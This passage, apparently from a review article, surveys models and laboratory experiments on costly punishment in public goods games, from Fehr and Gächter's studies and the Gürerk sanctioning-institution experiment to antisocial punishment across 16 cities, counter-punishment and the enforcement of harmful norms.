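For this to work, groups must stay different from one another, and the less successful ones must lose members or imitate the others often enough. Migration works against both, because newcomers bring their habits. Henrich and Boyd think people move between groups too much for genetic group selection to explain human cooperation, so they rely on culture, where newcomers can adopt local habits. The small burden of punishing also helps only once defectors are rare. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles acknowledge in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation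 and Can Proliferate When Rare* (2010) that the first punishers face many defectors and usually bear the burden alone.

Some models avoid this problem by letting people stay out of the joint activity. In one by Hauert and colleagues (2007), people who opt out displace defectors, and cooperators then displace those who opt out, so the population cycles between the three. *Joint effects of voluntary participation and group selection* (2022) combines this mechanism with competition between groups.

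Cooperation may not require competition between groups. In most models, according to *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, punishers respond to every free rider every time, which becomes a heavy burden in a large group. If members punish only occasionally, they share that burden. In a group of 25 where each member punishes with a probability of 10 percent, the chance that at least one will punish a given free rider is about 90 percent. In the paper's simulations, willingness to punish fell as groups grew but still produced a cooperation rate of nearly 95 percent.

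Experiments offer only indirect evidence that group selection shaped punishment. Rebers and Koopmans (2012), in *Altruistic Punishment and Between-Group Competition*, reasoned that if it did, people should punish defectors more when their group has a rival. Their participants did so, and they didn't punish cooperators any more than usual. That fits the theory, but people might also see more reason to enforce cooperation when their group is competing.

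*Cultural evolution in the laboratory* (2025) followed groups of ten over successive generations of participants. Contributions stayed high when punishing cost 1 cent. At 2 cents they fell, then recovered after three or four generations, but at 5 cents they had fallen to a fairly low level after nine generations. In one of the 1-cent series, punishment became rare while contributions remained high, much as the models predict for a norm that people seldom break.

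### Punishing only when others will join in

Boyd, Gintis and Bowles think punishment has difficulty getting started in most models because they unrealistically assume that a punisher will punish every defector regardless of what anyone else does. Anthropologists report that people in small societies usually gossip first, find out whether others agree, and act together if they do.

In their model, groups of 18 stay together for 25 periods on average. At the start, members can give up some of their payoff to signal that they are willing to punish. Each punisher has a threshold τ, and cooperates and punishes only if at least τ other people have signalled. If too few have, the punisher defects like everyone else and has lost only what it gave up to signal. Non-punishers defect at first but cooperate after being punished.

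Punishers also lose less when they act together, since an outnumbered target is unlikely to hurt anyone. If a lone punisher would lose k, each of n punishers loses k/n². Four punishers lose a sixteenth of k each, or a quarter of k in total. Acting together might also ease the fear of retaliation that people reported in Athens.

A punisher gains an advantage over non-punishers only in a group with exactly τ + 1 punishers, where losing any one of them would end both punishment and cooperation. If there are fewer, the signal is wasted, and if there are more, any one of them could stop punishing and still benefit from the others' cooperation. When punishers are rare and groups form at random, hardly any group reaches the threshold, so punishers die out.

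That changes if group members are slightly related, because punishers then meet one another more often than they would by chance. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles set relatedness at 0.07, a rough estimate for human foraging groups. When cooperation produced total benefits four times as large as what the cooperator gave up, punishers with a threshold of one, two or three could spread from very small numbers. With a threshold of three, at least four of the 18 members had to be willing to punish, and groups achieved about two-thirds of the maximum gains from cooperation.

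The population settles into a mixture of punishers and non-punishers. Second-order free riders, who never punish but cooperate when enough people signal, can replace the original non-punishers. They can't replace the punishers, because a group with fewer punishers than the threshold stops cooperating. So the number of punishers stays about the same.

The model needs a signal of willingness to punish that requires enough sacrifice to deter liars. Otherwise, people could pretend to be willing and then leave the work to others. The punishers' total loss must also fall steeply as more people join in. If it stayed the same however many took part, punishers would have to be much more common before selection favoured them. And when cooperation produced only twice what cooperators gave up, punishers could not spread from small numbers even among relatives.

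These conditions are easier to imagine in a band of foragers than among strangers on a train platform, who have had no earlier chance to signal that they would back each other up. If the strangers did weigh the benefits of stepping in, they should step in more often for worse violations, but researchers who staged littering in European cities found no such increase.

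## The first laboratory experiments on punishment, 1986 to 2006

In every model where punishment sustains a norm, some people must be willing to punish, and a simulation can't show whether real people are. In a laboratory, researchers can charge people to punish others and count how many pay. Players in the earliest experiments may have had selfish reasons to pay, so later researchers designed games in which a punisher could gain nothing.

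### Paying for fines

In 1986, the year of Axelrod's simulation, the social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi reported an experiment in *The Provision of a Sanctioning System as a Public Good*. Groups of four played a public goods game for several rounds. They could also pay into a punishment fund, which the experimenter used to fine whoever had contributed least. Players paid into the fund, and contributions to the public good rose. People who had said beforehand that they didn't trust others contributed the least when there were no fines, but they paid the most into the fund.

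Price (2002) cites Yamagishi for the point that punishment is itself a public good. But Yamagishi's players could still have been acting selfishly, because each group stayed together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that spending one token on fines leads a free rider to contribute 5 more tokens in each of the next ten rounds, and that each player gets back 0.4 of every token contributed. The player who paid for the fine then receives 5 × 0.4 × 10 = 20 tokens, so even someone who cares only about money would have reason to punish.

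Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, let players fine one another directly. The players shared a common pool resource, like a fishery or a groundwater basin, where it is hard to keep anyone out and whatever one person takes is gone for the rest. Some groups could talk, either once or repeatedly. Others couldn't talk but could pay a fee to fine another player, and others could talk once and then fine one another. Players paid to fine people who took too much. This helped little in groups that couldn't talk, because the fees and fines used up what they gained from restraint, but groups that had talked first did much better.

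Self-interest could also explain the punishment in this experiment. Fehr and Gächter point out that the groups stayed together, nobody knew how many rounds there would be, and players could develop individual reputations. A player might therefore have fined someone who took too much in the hope of earning more in later rounds.

Fines may also work less well for a shared resource than for a simple common pool of money. Cason and Gangadharan (2016), in *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, found that peer punishment increased neither cooperation nor yield in a nonlinear game, whether or not the players could talk, while talking helped much more. In the usual public goods game, every token contributed adds the same amount to the group's earnings, so everyone can see that giving more is better for the group. When the best contribution is somewhere between nothing and everything,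 players may disagree about who deserves a fine.

### Fixed and reshuffled groups

Fehr and Gächter tested whether people would still punish when it brought them no material benefit. They used the game described earlier, with groups of four. Each member had 20 tokens, and each token contributed returned 0.4 to every member. The 112 participants were students of subjects other than economics. Each played ten rounds with punishment and ten without, some starting with punishment and others without.

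The researchers announced that each set would last exactly ten rounds. If everyone is selfish, nobody punishes or contributes in the tenth round. Nothing that happens in the ninth round can change this, so punishing is pointless then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

Forty of the students stayed in the same group throughout. The computer put the other 72 into new groups every round, drawing each group from the 24 people in the session. Even in the fixed groups nobody could build up a reputation, because the screen listed the other members' contributions in a random order. These are the results, in tokens out of 20 except where marked:

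| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Reshuffled groups, average over all rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| Reshuffled groups, last round | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Reshuffled groups, share giving nothing in the last round | 75% | 8% |
| Fixed groups, average over all rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Fixed groups, last round | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| Fixed groups, share giving nothing in the last round | 53% | 0% |

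Contributions had also declined without punishment in 12 earlier experiments of this kind. Average contributions started at 40 to 60 percent of what players had, but by the last round 73 percent of 1,042 players gave nothing. In the new experiment, contributions with punishment held steady in the reshuffled groups and rose in the fixed ones.

When the researchers introduced punishment halfway through a session, contributions also jumped immediately, before anyone had been punished. They fell just as abruptly when the researchers removed the option to punish. Players evidently expected others to punish free riders.

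In one fixed group, all four members gave nothing in the last round without punishment and 20 tokens each in the last round with it. Two of the ten fixed groups did not come close to full cooperation, ending with averages of 13.5 and 10.5 tokens.

Fehr and Gächter explain the contrast by supposing that many people are conditional cooperators, who contribute as long as others do. Without punishment, they can respond to a free rider only by contributing less. This also hurts the other contributors, who then cut their own contributions, and cooperation breaks down. With punishment, a conditional cooperator can penalize only the free rider and keep contributing. In a model by Fehr and the economist Klaus Schmidt, even a minority of fair-minded people can enforce cooperation if they are able to punish, but a selfish minority can ruin it if nobody can.

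The fixed groups also agreed on how much to give. In their last round with punishment, 82.5 percent of players gave all 20 tokens. In the reshuffled groups, contributions were scattered over the whole range, and only 14 percent of players gave the most common amount, 15 tokens. Because nothing follows the last round, it is the same game for both, so the difference must come from what the players had experienced before. Members of a fixed group could learn what the others considered enough, but players in the reshuffled groups met new people every round. Punishment can apparently make people contribute more even when they have not agreed on a common rule.

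### How much did free riders lose?

Players mostly punished people who gave less than the rest. In the fixed groups, someone who fell 14 to 20 tokens short of the other members' average received 6.8 punishment points, which took away 68 percent of that round's earnings. People close to the average received far fewer. Players who gave more than the average also received some points, but how much more they gave had no significant effect on the number.

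For each additional token of shortfall, a player could expect about 0.24 more punishment points in the reshuffled groups and 0.42 in the fixed ones. Each point took 3 tokens from a player who had earned 30. At that level of earnings, keeping one more token gained a player 0.6 tokens but led to an expected loss of about 0.7 in the reshuffled groups and 1.25 in the fixed ones. Giving less than the others therefore lowered a player's expected earnings, though only slightly in the reshuffled groups.

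Punishment seems to have led players to contribute more. In the fixed groups, players who had kept some of their tokens and were punished contributed more in the next round 89 percent of the time, with an average increase of 4.6 tokens. In the reshuffled groups, they did so 78 percent of the time, with an average increase of 3.8 tokens. Some of these increases would probably have happened without punishment, since a player who gives unusually little in one round is likely to give more in the next.

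Punishers in the reshuffled groups could expect very little of this benefit. Fehr and Gächter put the chance of meeting the same three people again in the next round at less than 0.05 percent. But the chance of meeting one particular person again was 3 in 23, or 13 percent. If that person now gives 3.8 tokens more, the punisher can expect an extra 0.13 × 0.4 × 3.8, or about 0.2 tokens, in each later round. Over several rounds, that could conceivably add up to the 1 token it costs to assign a point.

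To rule this out, the researchers ran two more sessions, with 24 people in each, in which nobody met the same person twice within a set of rounds. That limited each set to six rounds. Contributions were slightly lower than in the ordinary reshuffled groups, but not significantly so. Players punished shortfalls just as heavily, and they were still punishing in the last round.

### Strangers who never meet again

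In 2002 Fehr and Gächter published a second experiment, with 240 students. No two students played together more than once in the rounds with punishment. Fehr and Gächter also simplified the punishment, so that each token spent on it took 3 tokens from the target, regardless of the target's earnings. Most later experiments use a similar fixed ratio.

In the earlier example, three players gave 20 tokens and had 24 each after the first stage, while the fourth gave nothing and had 44. The fourth player would have had 32 after also giving 20, so free riding gained that player 12 tokens. Each punishment point now removes 3 tokens, so four points cancel the gain.

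| Points assigned by the three contributors together | Free rider's earnings | Gain from free riding |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44 | 12 |
| 3 | 35 | 3 |
| 4 | 32 | 0 |
| 5 | 29 | −3 |
| 6 | 26 | −6 |

One point from each contributor is not quite enough to cancel the free rider's gain, so somebody has to spend a second token, and each would prefer that someone else did. If all three spend two, they end up with 22 tokens each, and the free rider is clearly worse off than if he or she had contributed. For smaller violations, the gain is 0.6 tokens for each token kept back, so one punishment point cancels the gain from keeping back five.

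The punishers do not benefit from the punishment. If the free rider responds by giving 20 tokens in the next round, the three other members of that round's group gain 8 tokens each, but the punishers are not among them. Yet 84.3 percent of the participants punished at least once in the six rounds, and 34.3 percent did so more than five times. About three-quarters of the punishments came from players who had given more than the average and went to players who had given less. Macmillan's *Altruistic punishment increases cooperation*, a textbook figure based on the data, shows cooperation rising from round to round with punishment and falling without it.

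Someone might still punish a free rider to make them treat others better, which would be unselfish but entirely calculated. A later experiment by Drew Fudenberg and Parag Pathak is evidence against this being the main motive. They hid punishments until the game was over, so punishing could not change how anyone played. People still did not punish significantly less, according to *The Co-Evolution of Fairness Preferences and Costly Punishment*.

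The 84.3 percent figure counts players who punished at least once in six rounds, while the 4 percent figure from the Athens subway counts littering cases in which passers-by intervened, so the two aren't directly comparable. But punishing was also much easier in the laboratory. In Fehr and Gächter's first experiment, players had to enter a number of points for each of the others, even if it was zero, and they punished anonymously, so they risked neither violence nor awkwardness. A passenger on a platform has to think of intervening and then do it face to face.

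Students may also be unusual. Bortolotti, Casari and Pancotto (2014), in *Norms of Punishment*, compared students with members of the general population from the same area. The opportunity to punish increased cooperation among the students but not in the general population. As a result, the students went from cooperating less than the others to cooperating more than them.

### Anger and fairness

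Fehr and Gächter think people punish because free riding makes them angry. For their first paper, they asked 33 people who hadn't taken part in the experiment to imagine giving 16 tokens while two others gave 14 and 18 and a fourth gave 2. These people rated how angry they would be if they then met the fourth person by accident, and the average was 5.7 on a scale from 1 to 7. The average fell to 3.8 when the three higher contributions were 3, 5 and 7 and the free rider still gave 2. Anger thus depended on the gap between the free rider's contribution and the others', as punishment did in the game.

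People asked to imagine being the free rider expected the others to be even angrier, with averages of 6.3 and 4.2. If most people expect anger and know that angry people punish, that would explain why contributions jumped as soon as punishment became possible.

But answers about an imagined meeting are weak evidence of why people punish in a game with real money. The questions in the 2002 study were also about imaginary scenarios, as *Evidence of an Alternative Currency for Altruism in Laboratory-Based Experiments* describes. Later experiments tested the role of anger more directly. *Communicating emotions, but not expressing them privately, reduces moral punishment* cites several in which researchers made participants angry and found that they punished more. In other experiments, people who had another way to vent their anger punished less. Venting seems to reduce punishment only if the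 other player hears about it, as the paper's title indicates. Perhaps angry players partly want the free rider to know that someone objects, and a punishment point conveys that as well as taking away money.

A contributor might also punish because they dislike having 24 tokens when the free rider has 44. Each token spent on punishment narrows that gap by 2, because the punisher loses 1 and the free rider loses 3. Anger and dislike of the gap usually lead to the same punishments, so it's hard to tell them apart in the experiments of 2000 and 2002.

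People give up money to punish unfairness in other games as well. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. A rejection leaves both with nothing, so someone who cares only about money should accept any positive offer. *Human Pro-Social Motivation and the Maintenance of Social Order* (Gächter, 2014) reports that people around the world tend to reject offers below about 20 percent. Researchers use the term "strong reciprocators" for people who are willing to reward kindness and punish unkindness even when they gain nothing from it. Gächter adds that experiments that find strong reciprocators always also find people who are mostly selfish.

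### Would people choose to live with punishment?

In all these public goods experiments, the researchers decided whether players could punish. Outside the laboratory, people can often leave a club or workplace whose members keep telling one another off. If the contributors left too, punishment would sustain very little cooperation. In 2006 the economists Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach published an experiment that gave people this choice. The study is also the first chapter of Gürerk's 2007 thesis, *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas*.

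The experiment had 84 participants, in seven populations of 12, who played for 30 rounds. At the start of each round, everyone chose between a group with sanctions and a group without. The members of each group then played a public goods game. Each member received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a shared pool, which the experimenter multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally among the group. Everyone then received another 20 tokens. Members of the group with sanctions could spend these to punish or reward one another. Each token spent either took 3 tokens from another member or gave that member 1.

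Only 37 percent of participants chose the group with sanctions in the first round. They contributed an average of 12.7 tokens, compared with 7.3 in the other group, but earned less, 38.1 tokens compared with 44.4, because they punished so much. Free riders did especially badly in the group with sanctions, earning 30.2 tokens, compared with 49.7 for free riders in the group without sanctions.

At this point, the most successful players were free riders in the group without sanctions, and in the second round more people joined that group and contributed nothing. But as free riders accumulated there, they had fewer and fewer contributors to profit from. From the fifth round on, they earned less than people who contributed at least 15 tokens in the group with sanctions, and players moved to that group.

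By the last round, 93 percent of participants had chosen the group with sanctions. Its members contributed 19.4 tokens on average, and the few people left in the other group contributed nothing. Members of the group with sanctions earned 51.4 tokens on average, just short of the maximum of 52, which is reached when everyone contributes everything and nobody punishes. When nobody in a group contributes, each member earns 40.

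Eleven of the 84 participants started this in the first round by joining the group with sanctions, giving at least 15 tokens and punishing low contributors. This cost them a lot, and the people who joined later got most of the benefit.

Punishing became easier as the group grew. When all 12 people are in one group, each gets back only 0.13 of a token for every token contributed, so a lone free rider gains about 17 tokens, compared with 12 in a group of four. But six punishment tokens cancel that gain, and the other 11 people can split them at about half a token each. In a group of four, each of the other three would have to spend one and a third tokens.

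### How newcomers adopted the local practice

When people moved to the group with sanctions, 80 percent of them contributed more than in the round before, and more than a quarter went from giving nothing to giving all 20 tokens. Of those who moved the other way, 71 percent cut their contributions, and 17 percent went from 20 tokens to nothing. The same people behaved very differently in the two groups, so the contrast between the groups can't just be due to generous people choosing one and selfish people the other.

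Self-interest is enough to explain why newcomers contributed, since they would otherwise have lost money to punishment. But 63 percent of them also punished other members as soon as they arrived. Nobody could make them do so, because players couldn't identify one another from round to round and so couldn't punish anyone for failing to punish.

Gürerk argues that newcomers readily punished others because of conformity, as in Henrich and Boyd's model, where a weak tendency to copy the majority is enough to sustain punishment once few people need punishing. The experiment fits that model well. About 40 percent of the group's members both contributed highly and punished during the last 20 rounds, and over the last ten rounds they earned only 1.3 percent less than high contributors who didn't punish. Newcomers could also learn the group's practice before joining, because after every round the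 screen showed what each person in both groups had contributed, earned and spent on sanctions.

Anger may also explain this behavior, instead of copying. People chose when to move, and someone who has just left a group full of free riders may arrive angry and ready to punish the next free rider. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to assign people to the group at random and vary how much punishment they saw there.

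Members could also reward one another, but rewards seem to have contributed little. A player's next contribution rose by about 0.44 tokens for each punishment token received, while rewards had no reliable effect. In a further experiment, Gürerk and colleagues offered groups with only one kind of sanction. A group that could only punish did as well as one that could do both, while cooperation in a group that could only reward started fairly high and then declined. Rewards mostly went to people who were already cooperating. They also have to continue for as long as people cooperate, whereas no one has to spend anything on punishment if everyone believes the threat.

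Participants may have been reluctant to join at first partly because they did not foresee how things would turn out. When Gürerk told new participants how earlier groups had fared, significantly fewer avoided the group with punishment. These participants reached full cooperation sooner and needed less punishment to get there.

### The replication in seven laboratories

The experiment involved only 84 people in one laboratory, and because players in the same population influence one another, it produced only seven independent observations. Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues repeated it in 2019–2021 with 1,008 people in seven European cities, using the original software and instructions (*The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*). In the table, the first figure in each pair is for the group with sanctions and the second for the group without.

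| | Chose sanctions, first round | Chose sanctions, last round | Contributions, last round | Earnings, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original experiment | 37% | 93% | 19.3 / 3.2 | 51.4 / 41.9 |
| Bologna | 59% | 81% | 16.1 / 3.0 | 48.0 / 41.8 |
| Nuremberg | 55% | 88% | 18.9 / 3.4 | 50.6 / 42.0 |
| Oxford | 57% | 64% | 14.4 / 2.2 | 42.6 / 41.3 |
| Utrecht | 56% | 92% | 18.2 / 2.1 | 49.1 / 41.3 |
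| Valencia | 69% | 92% | 10.7 / 1.3 | 45.3 / 40.8 |
| Warsaw | 53% | 83% | 18.0 / 2.4 | 45.8 / 41.4 |
| Zurich | 60% | 97% | 19.8 / 2.0 | 50.1 / 41.2 |

(For the original experiment's last round, the table gives 3.2 tokens as the average contribution without sanctions, where Gürerk reports zero. The two calculations may treat populations in which nobody chose that group differently.)

Before collecting data, Lo Iacono and colleagues set three conditions for a successful replication. A large majority had to choose sanctions in the last round, and the group with sanctions had to contribute significantly more and earn significantly more than the group without them. Five of the seven laboratories met all three conditions. In Oxford too few people chose sanctions, and in both Oxford and Warsaw the difference in earnings was not significant.

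In every city, more than half of the participants chose the group with sanctions in the first round, whereas the original participants had been reluctant to join it. The move towards sanctions was therefore less dramatic than in 2006. As in the original experiment, people in the group with sanctions earned less at first. In Valencia, 92 percent of people ended up in that group, even though they contributed only about half their tokens. They still earned more than people in the other group, where contributions had almost disappeared.

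All seven laboratories used the same cost of punishing and the same population size. Lo Iacono and colleagues say it remains unclear how expensive punishing could become before people stopped choosing the group with sanctions, and whether cooperation would be harder or easier in larger populations. They also warn that the result may not hold in places with other cultural traditions.

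## Punishment of cooperators and retaliation, from 2008

Most players in the early experiments were students in Western Europe or the United States. They mainly punished people who had contributed less than the rest, and they usually could not retaliate against whoever had punished them. When researchers ran the game in other places or let players retaliate, punishment often increased cooperation much less.

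### The same game in 16 cities

For *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter ran the same public goods game with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities. Groups of four stayed together for ten rounds without punishment and ten with it. The rules were otherwise those of Fehr and Gächter's 2002 experiment, in which each token spent on punishment took three from its target.

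In every city, some players punished people who had contributed as much as they had, or more, which Herrmann and colleagues call antisocial punishment. It was rare in Boston, but in some cities players punished these people as harshly as they punished free riders. Antisocial punishment varied far too much between cities to be explained by chance. Punishment of free riders varied much less, and that variation was only weakly significant (P = 0.059).

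The table lists the cities from the least antisocial punishment to the most, with average contributions in tokens out of 20.

| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Nottingham | 6.9 | 15.0 |
| St. Gallen | 10.1 | 16.7 |
| Chengdu | 8.0 | 13.9 |
| Zurich | 9.3 | 16.2 |
| Bonn | 9.2 | 14.5 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Dnipropetrovsk | 10.6 | 10.9 |
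| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Minsk | 10.5 | 12.9 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |

With punishment, average contributions ranged from 29 percent of players' tokens in Athens to 90 percent in Boston. Students in Copenhagen and Dnipropetrovsk behaved similarly without punishment, but the option to punish raised contributions by 6.2 tokens in Copenhagen and by only 0.3 in Dnipropetrovsk. In five of the 16 cities, punishment did not significantly change cooperation.

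Antisocial punishment seems to make punishment less effective at getting free riders to contribute more. For each city, Herrmann and colleagues estimated how much a below-average contributor's next contribution rose for each punishment point received. Across the 16 cities, the rank correlation between this increase and the amount of antisocial punishment was −0.87, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings.

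Suppose, with invented numbers, that a player who contributes nothing can expect five punishment points, which take away 15 tokens. Contributing all 20 tokens would lower the player's first-stage earnings by 12, so the player would gain 3 tokens by contributing if full contributors weren't punished. If full contributors can expect two points, contributing saves only 9 tokens in punishment, and the player does better by contributing nothing. Herrmann and colleagues also suggest that people in some cities may feel less ashamed when others punish them for a low contribution.

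National differences can't fully explain the link between antisocial punishment and lower contributions, because it also appears among groups in the same city. Within a city, an extra point of antisocial punishment was associated, on average, with later contributions about 1.3 tokens lower, after adjusting for how much the group gave in the first round. But the cities with the most antisocial punishment also had lower contributions in the first round with punishment, before anyone had experienced it. Players may have expected antisocial punishment, or something else about these cities, such as low trust, may have caused both the punishment and the low contributions.

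### Civic norms and the rule of law

Herrmann and colleagues compared punishment in each city with two measures of its country. One was a survey of how justifiable people found tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging. The other rated the rule of law, including the quality of the courts and the police. Where people condemned cheating more strongly, students punished free riders harder and cooperators less. A stronger rule of law also went with less punishment of cooperators, but it had no significant relation to the punishment of free riders.

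These results suggest that informal sanctions may work better where the police and courts also work well, although one might expect people to rely on informal sanctions most where those institutions work badly.

But it's hard to tell which feature of a country matters. *Understanding and addressing cultural variation in costly antisocial punishment* notes that the results also correlate highly with national income, and Herrmann and colleagues found a correlation with individualism. The 16 cities lie in only 15 countries, too few to separate influences that tend to occur together. The statistical tests use thousands of punishment decisions and account for group members' influence on one another, but not for everything else that students in the same country share, so they probably make the country-level results look more certain than they are.

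The students were similar in age, and most came from the middle or upper middle class. This makes the cities easier to compare, but the students don't represent whole societies, as Bortolotti and colleagues' comparison of students with other local people suggests.

Balliet and Van Lange (2013), in *Trust, Punishment, and Cooperation*, combined 83 studies from 18 countries and found that punishment raised contributions more where people trust one another more. Fifteen of the 83 results came from Herrmann and colleagues' experiment, so this is only partly independent support. *Punishment: one tool, many uses* also notes signs in the same data that studies with a positive effect were more likely to be published. Still, Balliet and Van Lange list six one-shot Russian samples from other work by Gächter and Herrmann in which punishment had almost no benefit on average, which is consistent with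 the small rise in Samara.

### Why punish someone who contributes?

Revenge is the most obvious explanation for antisocial punishment. Players didn't know who had punished them, but a free rider could reasonably suspect the high contributors. Across all 16 cities, players did more antisocial punishment after a round in which they had received more punishment. This effect was clearly significant in seven cities, weakly significant in two and not significant in the other seven. So revenge accounts for some antisocial punishment, though perhaps not for all of it everywhere.

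Some players may punish cooperators to retaliate in advance for punishment they expect. In most experiments, everyone punishes at the same time, so a free rider can't retaliate later in the same round. Nicklisch and Wolff (2011) gave players many punishment stages in each round. They found no sign in the first stage that players punished people who had contributed more than themselves, while retaliation appeared in the later stages. They conclude that most antisocial punishment in ordinary experiments is pre-emptive retaliation. If they are right, the usual design exaggerates how much people resent cooperators, but their experiment alone can't show that this also holds in Muscat or Athens.

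Low contributors might also dislike people who make them look bad. Psychologists call this do-gooder derogation, and it would explain punishment without any earlier provocation. The most generous players should then receive the most antisocial punishment, but in most of the cities, players who gave more received less of it. This fits better with another suggestion by Herrmann and colleagues, that some players punish a fellow contributor to make them give even more.

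In *Homo homini lupus*, Sylwester, Herrmann and Bryson (2013) argue instead that antisocial punishment is a form of competition for status. A player who spends one token to take three from someone else gains two relative to that person, even though both end up poorer. In the usual example, a free rider with 44 tokens is already 20 ahead of the contributors, but might still punish them to increase that lead or because they expect to lose some of it to punishment.

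If people punish cooperators only to get ahead of them, they should stop when punishment takes no more from the target than from the punisher. Sylwester and colleagues review experiments that varied the price:

- Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher found, with Swiss participants, that antisocial punishment disappeared when a punisher lost as much as the target.
- Egas and Riedl, with Dutch speakers, found that it made up 28 percent of punishments when the target lost three times as much as the punisher. This fell to around 20 percent when both lost the same, and to 13 percent when the punisher lost three times as much.
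- Carpenter found that free riders in the United States punished cooperators regardless of the price.

Competition for rank may well explain why antisocial punishment is more common when punishing is cheap. But it can't explain why someone would give up three tokens to take one away from another player, since the punisher falls further behind.

Antisocial punishment may also discourage cooperators less than one would expect. Sylwester and colleagues note that in 12 of the 16 cities, it did not significantly reduce its targets' later contributions. The punishers were anonymous, so the targets may have assumed that a more generous player had punished them and that they deserved it. Antisocial punishment could still undermine cooperation in those cities by giving free riders less reason to contribute.

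### When the punished can hit back

Outside the laboratory, people often know who punished them. *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games* (Nikiforakis, 2008) found that cooperators were less willing to punish free riders who could retaliate, and that cooperation broke down. Groups in which players could retaliate earned less than groups without any punishment, even though free riding was widespread in the latter. Players retaliated against about a quarter of all punishments, partly for strategic reasons and partly for revenge.

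*Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games* (Nikiforakis, 2004), an earlier version of the study, shows how cooperation failed in individual groups. The experiment added a third stage to Fehr and Gächter's game, in which punished players saw who had punished them and could punish those people in return. Groups that stayed together contributed an average of 3.5 tokens without punishment, 8.4 when players could punish and retaliate, and 14.8 in a control session where they could punish but not retaliate. By the last round, only one of the six groups that could retaliate averaged more than 5 tokens.

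In one group, three players contributed all 20 tokens for most of the game, while the fourth never gave more than 13. The three seldom punished the fourth and cut their own contributions sharply from the seventh round. By the last round, the group gave almost nothing. In another group, a single player assigned 77 punishment points but failed to raise cooperation, and eventually gave less too. These are only six groups of students at one university, but they suggest that cooperation can fail both when cooperators rarely punish and when only one player punishes heavily.

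Retaliation makes punishment more expensive. A punisher usually spends one token to take three from the target. If a quarter of targets retaliate with equal force, the punisher can expect to lose another 0.75 tokens, which raises the total cost from 1 to 1.75. The true risk might be higher, because people presumably avoid punishing those who look most likely to retaliate. In the 2004 experiment, most of those who retaliated in the fixed groups used at least as many points as they had received.

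Free riders also responded less to punishment. In these fixed groups, 30 percent of the punished players contributed more in the next round, compared with 89 percent in Fehr and Gächter's experiment. Nikiforakis suggests that the free riders saw how rarely cooperators punished and expected cooperation to collapse anyway.

### Feuds, messages and anger

If a quarter of punishments provoke retaliation, long feuds could follow. Nikiforakis and Engelmann (2011), in *Altruistic punishment and the threat of feuds*, let players keep punishing one another for as many stages as they liked. Feuds were rare because players saw the danger and avoided them. But when players kept the same identification numbers, so that a quarrel could continue into later rounds, this caution made them much less willing to punish free riders, and contributions declined. The number of feuds is therefore a poor measure of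 the harm that retaliation does. In a later experiment by Engelmann and Nikiforakis, punishment still produced no gain in earnings over 30 rounds.

Denant-Boemont, Masclet and Noussair found in 2007 that players used a later punishment stage both for revenge and to punish people who had failed to punish low contributors. The second use resembles the metanorm in Axelrod's simulation, but the option to punish in return still lowered cooperation overall.

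Players in these experiments usually had no way to tell their targets why they were punishing them. Andrighetto, Brandts and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-Punishment, Communication and Cooperation among Partners*, thought that targets might therefore mistake the enforcement of a norm for a personal attack. They ran a 30-round game with 192 students in Valencia, who could recognise one another from round to round. Some students could send a message when they punished someone, asking for a particular contribution and giving a reason. Others had to write a message whenever they retaliated, and a third group could do both.

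All three forms of communication led to higher contributions and earnings than silent punishment, with no significant difference among the three. Players often used the messages that accompanied retaliation to say how much people should contribute. Communication may therefore have helped mainly by making the group's norm clear, rather than by making particular punishments seem fairer.

*Motivations behind Peer-to-Peer (Counter-)Punishment in Public Goods Games* (Kamei and Tabero, 2025) used conversations between players to study their motives. Some of the 336 students in York played individually, while others made each decision in a team of three after a minute of online chat. The option to punish and retaliate raised contributions somewhat among both individuals and teams, but not significantly. With only 10 or 12 groups in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate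 effect. No condition allowed punishment without retaliation, so the results can't show how much retaliation reduced cooperation.

Players who had punished low contributors faced about as much retaliation as those who had punished other players. The chats suggest that teams punished low contributors because low contributions annoyed them, and retaliated because being punished annoyed them too. Fehr and Gächter's explanation is that people punish free riders because free riding makes them angry. Anger may also help explain why free riders don't accept the punishment.

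### Enforcing a harmful norm

In the experiments so far, punishment fails to support a useful norm, but in Boyd and Richerson's model it can also sustain a harmful one. Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues (2017), in *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms*, tested this by changing only the marginal per capita return in the public goods game.

Groups of four students in Melbourne played for 20 rounds. For some groups, each token contributed returned 0.25 to every member, so the group got back exactly what it put in. For others the return was 0.20, and the group lost a fifth of every contribution. The sensible choice for everyone, selfish or not, was to contribute nothing. These were the average contributions per round, out of a maximum of 20 tokens:

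| Return to each member | Effect on the group | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | None | 1.6 | 5.6 |
| 0.20 | Harmful | 0.7 | 3.4 |

Punishment raised contributions in both versions, and low contributors received most of it. In the harmful version, players contributed 2.7 more tokens per round with punishment. They lost a fifth of that, or 10.8 tokens each over 20 rounds. This is small compared with the 600 tokens each player received in total, but it doesn't include what they lost through punishment itself.

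To test whether a norm explained this, Abbink and colleagues showed the instructions for the harmful game to 115 other students and asked how socially appropriate each contribution was. They paid students for matching the most common answer, so the students had a reason to report what they thought others believed and not just their own opinion. More than half rated contributing nothing as very inappropriate.

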